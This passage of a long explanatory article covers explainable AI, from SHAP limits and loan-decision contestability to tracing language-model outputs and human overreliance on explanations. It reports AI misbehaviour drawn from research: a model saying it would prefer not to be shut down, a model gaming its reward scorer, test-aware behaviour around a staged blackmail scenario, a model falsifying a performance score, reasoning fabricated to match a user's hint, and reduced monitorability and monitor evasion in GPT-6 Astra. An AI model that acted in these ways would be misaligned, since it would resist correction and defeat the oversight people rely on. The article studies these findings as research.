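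Suppose, for example, that account age is the only input and the reference is a single borrower with a ten-year-old account. In one model, the score rises steadily from 1 at five years to 2 at ten. In another, it falls from 1.2 at four years to 0.8 at six, passing through 1 at five, and then climbs to 2 at ten. Both models give an applicant with a five-year-old account a share of −1, because both score her at 1 and the reference borrower at 2. If she waits a year, her score will rise in the first model and fall in the second, but she can't tell from the share which model she faces.

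Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test with two possible answers, such as "the score rises with this input" and "the score falls". They ask how often a person who sees only the shares is guaranteed to answer correctly, whichever model produced them. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, the guaranteed performance is no better than random guessing. The result also requires that the inputs vary over a range and that the reference group include people outside the neighbourhood in question. Most realistic uses meet both conditions.

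The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP explanation misleads. It also doesn't apply to linear models, where the shares and the reference averages together reveal the weights. But the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't limited to contrived curves.

To find out what happens at six years, they recommend running the model at six years. Once the question is precise, querying the model directly and repeatedly can work better than many elaborate methods.

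Correlated inputs cause a different difficulty. Suppose people who apply for a lot of credit also tend to pay late. One training run may then put most of the weight on late payments and another on credit enquiries, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the weights swap, so it can't be stable. Switching to a readable model doesn't solve this, because its formula changes too.

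### How data scientists misread the tools

These limits matter most when people don't know about them. Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists' use of such tools in 2020. According to Krishna and colleagues, the data scientists did not understand the leading methods well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models.

Even experts can misread Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers interpreted values near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. But an input can have a share of zero and still affect the output. In the lending example, with the newer accounts as the reference, account age has a share of exactly zero because the applicant is average in this respect, yet the formula still adds 0.2 points for every year.

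People can make the opposite mistake with large shares and treat them as real-world causes. A share of −0.5 for enquiries, like the weights of the lending formula, describes how the score is calculated, not why people default.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know whether it was a mistake, which is different from knowing how the model reached it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was a mistake.

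A lender may refuse someone who would have repaid, but nobody can observe this in advance, and every lender that uses a cut-off accepts some such errors. It is more useful to call a decision wrong when it violates the lender's own policy. For example, a lender might approve applicants who have at least a 73 percent chance of repaying. If 80 percent of people with an applicant's record repay but the model calculates 50 percent, refusing her violates that policy, even if she would later have defaulted.

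The usual hope is that an explanation will expose such an error because the applicant will spot something that contradicts common sense. A decision tree that researchers trained on the German loan data refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get.

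This tree clearly contains an error, but the error may not be in the refusal. The applicant may have been a bad risk at either amount, in which case the mistake would have been to approve the larger loan. In an example adapted from the paper, the cut-off is 50 percent and the model doubles everyone's true chance of repaying if that chance is below 50 percent. Someone with a true chance of 20 percent gets a result of 40 percent and is rightly refused, while a very similar person with a true chance of 26 percent gets 52 percent and is wrongly approved. Comparing the two reveals an error in the model but does not entitle the refused person to a loan.

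The researchers prove results of this kind for counterfactual explanations, for LIME, and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. Even if the applicant's common sense is correct, a conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near her case. The conclusion is weaker still for LIME, because the error may affect a probability without changing any decision. The proofs don't cover SHAP, though the researchers expect their conclusion to extend to other methods.

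They propose three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision:

- **Wrong inputs.** If the late payment on the applicant's record never happened, the corrected score is 1 and the lender's own rule approves her.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Suppose the lender trains ten models in the same way, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting values. Six refuse her and four approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least four of the ten models get it wrong, so the estimated chance of error is at least 40 percent.
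- **Facts the model ignores.** She might show a permanent employment contract that the formula has no input for.

To provide this evidence, the lender would have to show applicants their recorded inputs, let them try a limited number of other values, and report how many equally good models would have approved them. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this costs money and may expose trade secrets.

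The argument is convincing for the errors it covers, but by design it does not cover decisions that are wrong for ethical reasons, such as those based on nationality in the Dutch benefits case. An explanation can also lead someone to the right evidence. If the applicant sees that a late payment lowered her score, she learns that the lender has one on file, although she could learn the same from a list of her inputs, with less room for confusion.

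*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) claims that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This is true of LIME applied to a complex model, but not of SHAP applied to the lending formula, where the shares are exact but hard to interpret.

### Where these methods remain useful

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept most of these results and still use the methods for a more modest purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals for engineers to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. On this view, an explanation can be useful without proving anything, because it can suggest what to check next.

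How useful an explanation is depends on its purpose, as the German loan data show. Learning that the tree errs on some cases close to theirs was of little use to the refused applicant, but it is useful to an engineer. The researchers had let this tree grow to 16 levels, and it classified only 68 percent of the test cases correctly, less than the roughly 70 percent that approving everyone would have achieved. A tree with three levels reached 73 percent. An engineer who noticed the odd result for the loan amount could have suspected that the larger tree had learned chance patterns in the training data, and confirmed this by comparing the two trees.

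Explanations can also help engineers find leakage, where a model learns from information that would not be available when it makes a real prediction. If the number of calls from debt collectors ranks as the most important input for most past borrowers, an engineer can check whether the lender records those calls only after borrowers miss payments and, if so, remove the input and retrain the model. A hospital's engineers might similarly find that a model relies on a watermark in its X-rays. Engineers who check a suspicion that turns out to be false lose an afternoon, but an applicant given a false explanation may spend months fixing the wrong thing and may not get a loan as a result.

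Manipulation also matters less here, because engineers have less reason to deceive themselves than a lender has to deceive a regulator. Engineers can choose the reference group to suit their question and rerun the model to test what the explanation suggests. This testing is essential, since Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists struggled with this kind of debugging.

An engineer who notices a suspicious input in an explanation and confirms it with a direct test has found a real fault in the model. However, an explanation without suspicious inputs doesn't show that the model is sound.

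## How far can the output of a large language model be explained?

The methods for explaining scoring models account for a single number. A chatbot's answer is a text, and each token in it depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has just produced. Suppose the refused applicant asks the lender's chatbot how long her late payment will count against her, and it wrongly answers "six years". The lending formula counts only late payments from the past year. The chatbot had received the lender's policy, which states this rule, and a general leaflet, which states that credit files show late payments for six years. Many web pages in the model's training data probably say the same as the leaflet.

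To find out where a large language model's answer came from, an engineer can look for the answer in the training data, trace the calculation inside the model, read any reasoning the model wrote before answering, or ask the model.

### Estimating the influence of a training text

The surest way to find out whether a certain web page affected the answer would be to retrain the model without it, but that costs too much. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula:

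influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the trained parameters, z for a training text, and f for the quantity to explain, such as the model's score for the token "six". The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how much the model's error on the text would change if each parameter alone were increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why there is a minus sign.

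H is the Hessian, a table that describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the shift in the parameters larger where this constraint is weaker. The test gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how much the score f would change if each parameter rose slightly, so multiplying by it converts the shift in the parameters into a shift in the score. Dividing the result by the number of training texts gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of z.

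This example shows the calculation for a model with one parameter. Suppose a lender predicts the same chance of repayment for everyone, and has learned the value 0.8 from 100 loans, of which 80 were repaid. The error on a loan is half the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the loan was repaid and 0 if not. For one more repaid loan, the training gradient is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The Hessian is 1. The test gradient is also 1, because the quantity to explain is the prediction itself. The influence is therefore 0.2, and dividing it by the 100 original loans gives an estimated rise of 0.002 in the prediction. Retraining on all 101 loans gives a prediction of 81/101, a rise of about 0.00198.

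The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far more than any computer can store. Grosse and colleagues approximated it by treating the model's layers as independent and building each layer's part from much smaller tables. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters.

In one test, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning; one was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with a ship's crew to stay. Another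 influential text described a man close to death in a desert. The researchers conclude that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data and not from sophisticated planning.

They also found that influence is usually spread over many training texts. For the answer "six years", an accurate result would probably be a long list of pages, each with a little influence. A text had a clear influence only if it mentioned the subject of the prompt before the subject of the answer. The sentence "Austin is the capital of Texas" would therefore have little influence on how a model completes "The capital of Texas is".

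These estimates are much less certain than the one for the 101 loans. Earlier studies found that influence functions are often poor at predicting how retraining changes a neural network. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their method against a more modest target, the effect of adjusting the finished model to one text while keeping it close to its current state. They left open how well this reflects real training. They also searched only a fraction of the training data and covered only pretraining, although later training stages shape much of a chatbot's behaviour.

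### Why a matching text is not a cause

A simpler approach is to search the training data for passages that appear word for word in the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It works for models such as OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, because their training data are public.

The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each search step halves the remaining list, so about 42 steps are enough for four trillion tokens. The tool looks for the longest exact matches and ranks the documents that contain them.

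Suppose it finds the chatbot's sentence about six years on a debt advice site. The model could have learned the sentence there, but if hundreds of other pages contain the same information, removing this one would not change the answer. The model might also have copied the sentence from the leaflet in its prompt. To show that a text is a cause of the answer, an engineer needs to compare what the model does with and without it. *TRAK* (2023), a paper on another method of estimating influence, uses a benchmark built on such a comparison. The model first trains on a known set of texts, and the benchmark counts only the facts that the model gets right after this training but not before.

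A training text can also be a cause of an output without matching it word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Every new name interrupts the match, so the tool finds only short fragments that many programs share. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly the true source was ranked.

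Matches may also be outside the part of the answer that people most want explained, such as the decision in a moral judgment. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Few of the model's words matched the training data. Of those that did, 86 percent were in its reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision itself. The decision's share was bound to be small because a decision takes only a few words.

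A long match can still be useful evidence of memorisation. If an answer repeats 50 tokens of an unusual passage, the model has very probably memorised that passage, unless it was in the prompt.

### Tracing the steps inside the model

An engineer can also look inside the model for the steps that led to the answer. Single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network to reproduce the neurons' output with many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

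In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They substituted these features for the model's neurons to build a replacement model that approximates the original. For each prompt, they added correction terms for the remaining differences and copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. They dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand to produce a diagram called an attribution graph.

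For example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Changing only the Texas step changed the answer as predicted, which is strong evidence that the answer depended on that step.

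The method can also explain stranger outputs. The researchers examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers. When asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then reminded the user to call the emergency number if they witnessed a crime. Of 50 sampled endings to this answer, 42 percent mentioned the emergency number and 56 percent encouraged the user to vote. After the researchers suppressed the features related to the scoring biases, these shares fell to 6 and 0 percent. The researchers already knew about the planted goal, which made this easier than finding an unknown one.

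Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of the model's calculation. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it, so a lender can't do this for every answer it gives a customer.

The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns. The engineer wants to know why the model relied on the leaflet for its answer "six years" when the policy was in the same prompt, and the reason may well lie in these patterns. Finding nothing suspicious is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since the researchers think it quite likely that their method would miss an important step.

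### Reading words that the model has not written

A newer method looks for words that the model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

token scores = W · norm(J · h)

The list of numbers h is the model's internal state at one layer and one token. The table J gives the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of a small change in h on the model's final state at this token and later ones. Norm rescales the result, and W is the model's last step, which turns a final state into token scores. The engineer gets a ranked list of words for each layer.

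Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8" without mentioning a spider, but the internal pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to those for China.

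Most of the model's work doesn't pass through these patterns, which make up less than a tenth of its internal activity. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, Claude said French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Researchers can therefore use the lists to find intermediate steps in reasoning, but may learn little from them about how a model produces routine text. The lists also include only concepts that fit into a single token, and they are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

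The method also supports the earlier evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

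A list of words still needs interpretation. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score, "manipulation" appeared in its list. This could reflect a plan to deceive, or the model may only have been classifying the text it was writing. Changing the pattern and watching the result would help tell which, as it did with the spider. Anthropic has published code for the method, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, because its parameters are secret.

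### Does the written reasoning show how the answer arose?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps help the model solve long problems, because each new token depends on the steps already written. But a model can also reach its answer in a way that the text leaves out. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

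One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

Another test inserts hints about the answers, some of them wrong, into questions. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports on such an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. If a model picks B without a hint and C with a hint for C, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention it. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. The Decoder reports that the rates fell to 20 and 29 percent in potentially harmful cases and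 were also lower for harder questions.

The result shows that a factor's absence from a model's written reasoning is poor evidence that the factor had no effect. It doesn't show that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. A model can use a hint to a test question without writing anything down, but it is less able to leave steps unwritten when a task has many that depend on one another.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8 percent neither did. If the lender's chatbot does not show customers its reasoning, engineers should therefore save the reasoning with the answer.

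Attribution graphs can sometimes expose unfaithful reasoning directly. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer as 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. In an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and the model gave the correct result whatever the user suggested.

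### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful for supervision if a person or program reading it can detect misbehaviour. Researchers call this monitorability. *Lie to Me* distinguishes it from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves key factors out of its reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this kind of supervision was less reliable for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than for earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

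OpenAI says that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which the model was told to do so. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. These findings don't show that Astra conceals its reasoning in normal use, but they do mean that a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour when it comes from Astra than the same text would be from Sol.

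### Asking the model

The easiest way to explain an output is to ask the model why it gave that answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with simple arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, then explained that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph shows a different method. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, these gave 95. The model had probably learned its explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, a separate process from learning to add.

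Some of a model's self-reports depend on its internal state. Anthropic asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The Jacobian lens showed "soccer" in the model's internal state before Claude answered, and when the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This shows that a self-report can be accurate, but the researchers had deliberately looked for patterns the model could put into words, and other internal processes are harder for it to report.

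According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), a model's statement about itself counts as evidence only if it refers to the system that produced it and depends on the state it describes. Šekrst tested small models whose training stages are public by asking them about consciousness. Of 25 answers from the final version of OLMo 2, 23 were denials of being conscious. When the prompt told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 answers were claims to be conscious. When the prompt asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human's day.

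The study also traced the usual denial of consciousness to the example dialogues used in later training. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in those dialogues, but only 0.28 times per billion in Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and never in the Pile, an older collection of training text. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained claims of consciousness. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent, though consistency could also come from training.

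The second condition is also useful for judging ordinary explanations. The account of carrying the 1 doesn't meet it, because the model didn't add that way, but the report about the sport does. If an engineer asks the lender's chatbot why it said "six years", it may reply that credit files show late payments for that long. This explanation sounds reasonable whether the figure came from the leaflet or the training data, so the engineer should treat it as a guess to test.

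Asking a model to check its own reasoning has a similar weakness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its earlier solutions in a separate chat. It flagged all 13 questions where people had confirmed a clearly illogical step, but also 40 of the other 56.

A chatbot can still correctly explain why the applicant was refused if it receives her inputs and the lending formula. It can state, for example, that removing the late payment would raise her score to 1. An engineer can check this with the formula, without knowing how the chatbot produced the sentence.

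### What an engineer can establish about one answer

For most faults, the best first step is to change the input. Because the model's answers vary, the engineer runs it 100 times on the saved text that the chatbot received and 100 times on the same text without the leaflet. If "six years" appears in 90 answers with the leaflet and in 4 without, the leaflet clearly caused most of the wrong answers, and the lender can fix the problem by removing it. If "six years" still appears in about 90 answers without the leaflet, the engineer has to look elsewhere, for example in the training data. The test shows whether a change in the input alters the answer, but not how the model processes the input.

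How much further the engineer can go depends on what the developer has published.

| Published | Example | What an outside engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and parameters | OLMo 2 | Search the data, estimate influence, read and change internal features, test inputs |
| Parameters only | Kimi K3 | Read and change internal features, test inputs |
| Neither | GPT-6 Astra | Test inputs, read any reasoning the provider shows, ask the model |

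An engineer who has the model's parameters can sometimes identify an intermediate step and confirm it by changing it, as in the Texas and spider examples. Drawing attribution graphs for Kimi K3 would first require training a replacement model, which would be a huge task given Kimi K3's size. The Jacobian lens needs no second network, so it is probably the more practical place to start.

If the training data are secret, an engineer who finds a chatbot's exact sentence on a website can't tell whether the developer trained the model on that page. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that researchers can connect what a model has learned to its sources only if the developer fully discloses both the parameters and the data. Even then, the engineer could only estimate each text's influence, because proving it would require retraining the model.

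If the parameters are secret too, outsiders can't check an account of the model's internal steps, because they can't intervene in the calculation. The provider's own engineers can use all these methods, but the lender has to rely on their findings. Input tests are still possible as long as the provider keeps the version that answered the applicant.

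## What do people without technical training learn from explanations?

An engineer who doubts an explanation can test it by rerunning the system, but a loan officer or an applicant usually has only the explanation. It may make them feel that they understand the system, help them predict its outputs, help them notice its mistakes, or enable them to act on a decision or object to it. An explanation can do one of these without the others, so researchers have to measure each separately.

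| What the person gains | How researchers can measure it | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| A feeling of understanding | People rate their own understanding | The applicant says the refusal letter is clear |
| Correct prediction | People guess the system's output for new cases | She guesses whether someone with four enquiries would get the loan |
| Noticing errors | People see right and wrong outputs and decide which to accept | The loan officer overrules a score based on a mistyped account age |
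| Acting or objecting | Researchers follow what people do next | The applicant gets a false late payment corrected |

According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), studies of non-experts typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they trust the system at the right times, or how much they say they understand and trust it. None of these measures shows whether anyone got a wrong decision changed, which seems to get the least attention.

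### Why people overestimate their understanding

Most people overestimate how well they understand a bicycle until they have to explain how it works. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of a lending model produce the same illusion.

Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Coloured cells, based on SHAP, showed how much each input had raised or lowered the predicted risk. After exploring the table, participants described in writing how the model worked, then answered eight questions about what it would predict. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs.

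The 107 online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 on average before they saw any explanations and at 4.75 afterwards. On average, they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have given 1.86. Struggling with the questions had not made them doubt themselves, as their average rating was still 4.63 after they had answered. It dropped to 3.64 only once they saw their results.

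Another 40 people did the study with a supervisor present. They spent nearly ten minutes exploring the table, compared with about four minutes for the online participants, but answered only 2.85 questions correctly on average. Predicting the output of a model made of 100 decision trees from a few examples is hard, so participants might have done better with a simpler model. But all the online participants had a university degree, and there is little reason to expect the general public to do better.

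Other research suggests that the illusion is strongest where it does the most harm. A survey of experiments, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites a finding that novices gain less from explanations than experts do but are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found an explanation easiest when they understood what it stated but misjudged what it left open.

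People can also learn from an explanation without feeling that they understand more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites a study in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their test results but not their sense of understanding. A lender that asks customers whether its refusal letters are clear therefore learns little about what they have understood.

### Does a visible formula help people notice mistakes?

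People can predict a model's outputs better if they can see a short formula. Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through models by hand and say how small changes in the input would affect the result (*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019). Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

Noticing mistakes is a different skill. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight inputs, and people saw either its predictions alone or its formula as well. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers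 presented the model.

As expected, people who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions. Doing so would have helped them, since on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than people who adjusted its predictions.

The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Those who could see it also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people without any model did best. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave similar results.

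The most likely reason is that people who are busy reading a formula overlook that an apartment is unusual. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of the visible formula essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note that an apartment was unusual.

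The result is compatible with the pneumonia case because researchers there asked doctors about one specific rule, while the apartment hunters were laypeople who had to notice the problem themselves. A lender could apply both remedies from the later experiments by having loan officers assess an application before they see its score and by flagging unusual applications.

### When explanations make people accept wrong advice

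Overreliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. If a system makes ten mistakes and a loan officer accepts eight of them, the overreliance rate is 80 percent. An explanation should reduce this rate by giving people a chance to spot faulty reasoning, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing.

Early studies seemed encouraging because people made better decisions with explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a flaw in this evidence. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. When the AI is much better than people, they can improve just by agreeing with it more often, whether or not they understand anything.

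Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. When the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted, accuracy was 88 percent, which was not a significant change.

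Explanations had little overall effect because they tended to raise participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, though, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to see. Explanations written by human experts didn't improve accuracy either, although on the beer reviews 70 percent of participants who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

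### When explanations reduce overreliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, checking the explanation of a logic question took about as much work as answering the question. People may reasonably skip checking when it saves them no work.

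Across five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. Solving a 50 by 50 maze takes a long time, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much faster. When participants instead received the route as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), they relied on wrong suggestions as much as people without any explanation. In a test with 15 people, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced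 overreliance.

Explanations can therefore help when they make a mistake much easier to find. But a route through a maze is unusual because anyone can use it to check the answer completely, which a SHAP chart doesn't allow. If the chart shows that enquiries lowered an applicant's score by half a point, a loan officer can't tell from it whether half a point is right, but he can compare the number of enquiries with her credit file. An explanation that lists the recorded inputs next to the documents they came from would probably reduce his mistakes more than a chart of each input's influence.

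### Fluent explanations from language models

A chatbot can explain any answer in good prose, including a wrong one. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) cites a series of studies in which people sometimes switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading a persuasive but misleading explanation.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested which kinds of explanation help by showing people answers to hard entrance exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The shares of wrong answers accepted in the table were calculated from the paper's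 other figures.

| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their data support this only in part. Both kinds of explanation led people to accept more answers, but the increase was mainly in correct answers. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so a five-point difference in how often people accepted wrong answers could easily be chance. They also claim that these explanations increased false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were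 wrong. However, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for a one-sided argument and 40.9 percent for arguments on both sides.

Explanations that give arguments for and against an answer look the most promising, because only the group that saw them accepted noticeably more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But that group still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. No type of explanation made up for people's inability to check an answer themselves.

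Sources may help people more than explanations do. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. This fits the maze results, since a source gives people something to check. If the lender's chatbot says that a late payment counts for six years and links to the lender's policy, the applicant can open the policy and see that it counts for only one year.

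A chatbot can also express how certain it is. Research summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people rely less on language models that express uncertainty. This is an improvement only if people become more cautious about the wrong answers in particular. A more specific approach is to explain why the model is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of a fact-checking verdict with explanations of how the evidence makes the model uncertain about it. The second kind at least shows readers which evidence to check.

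### Why this outcome and not another?

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The computer scientist Tim Miller drew this conclusion from social science research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Chromik and colleagues followed his guidelines by designing their table to let users compare several loan requests and to leave out inputs with a negligible effect.

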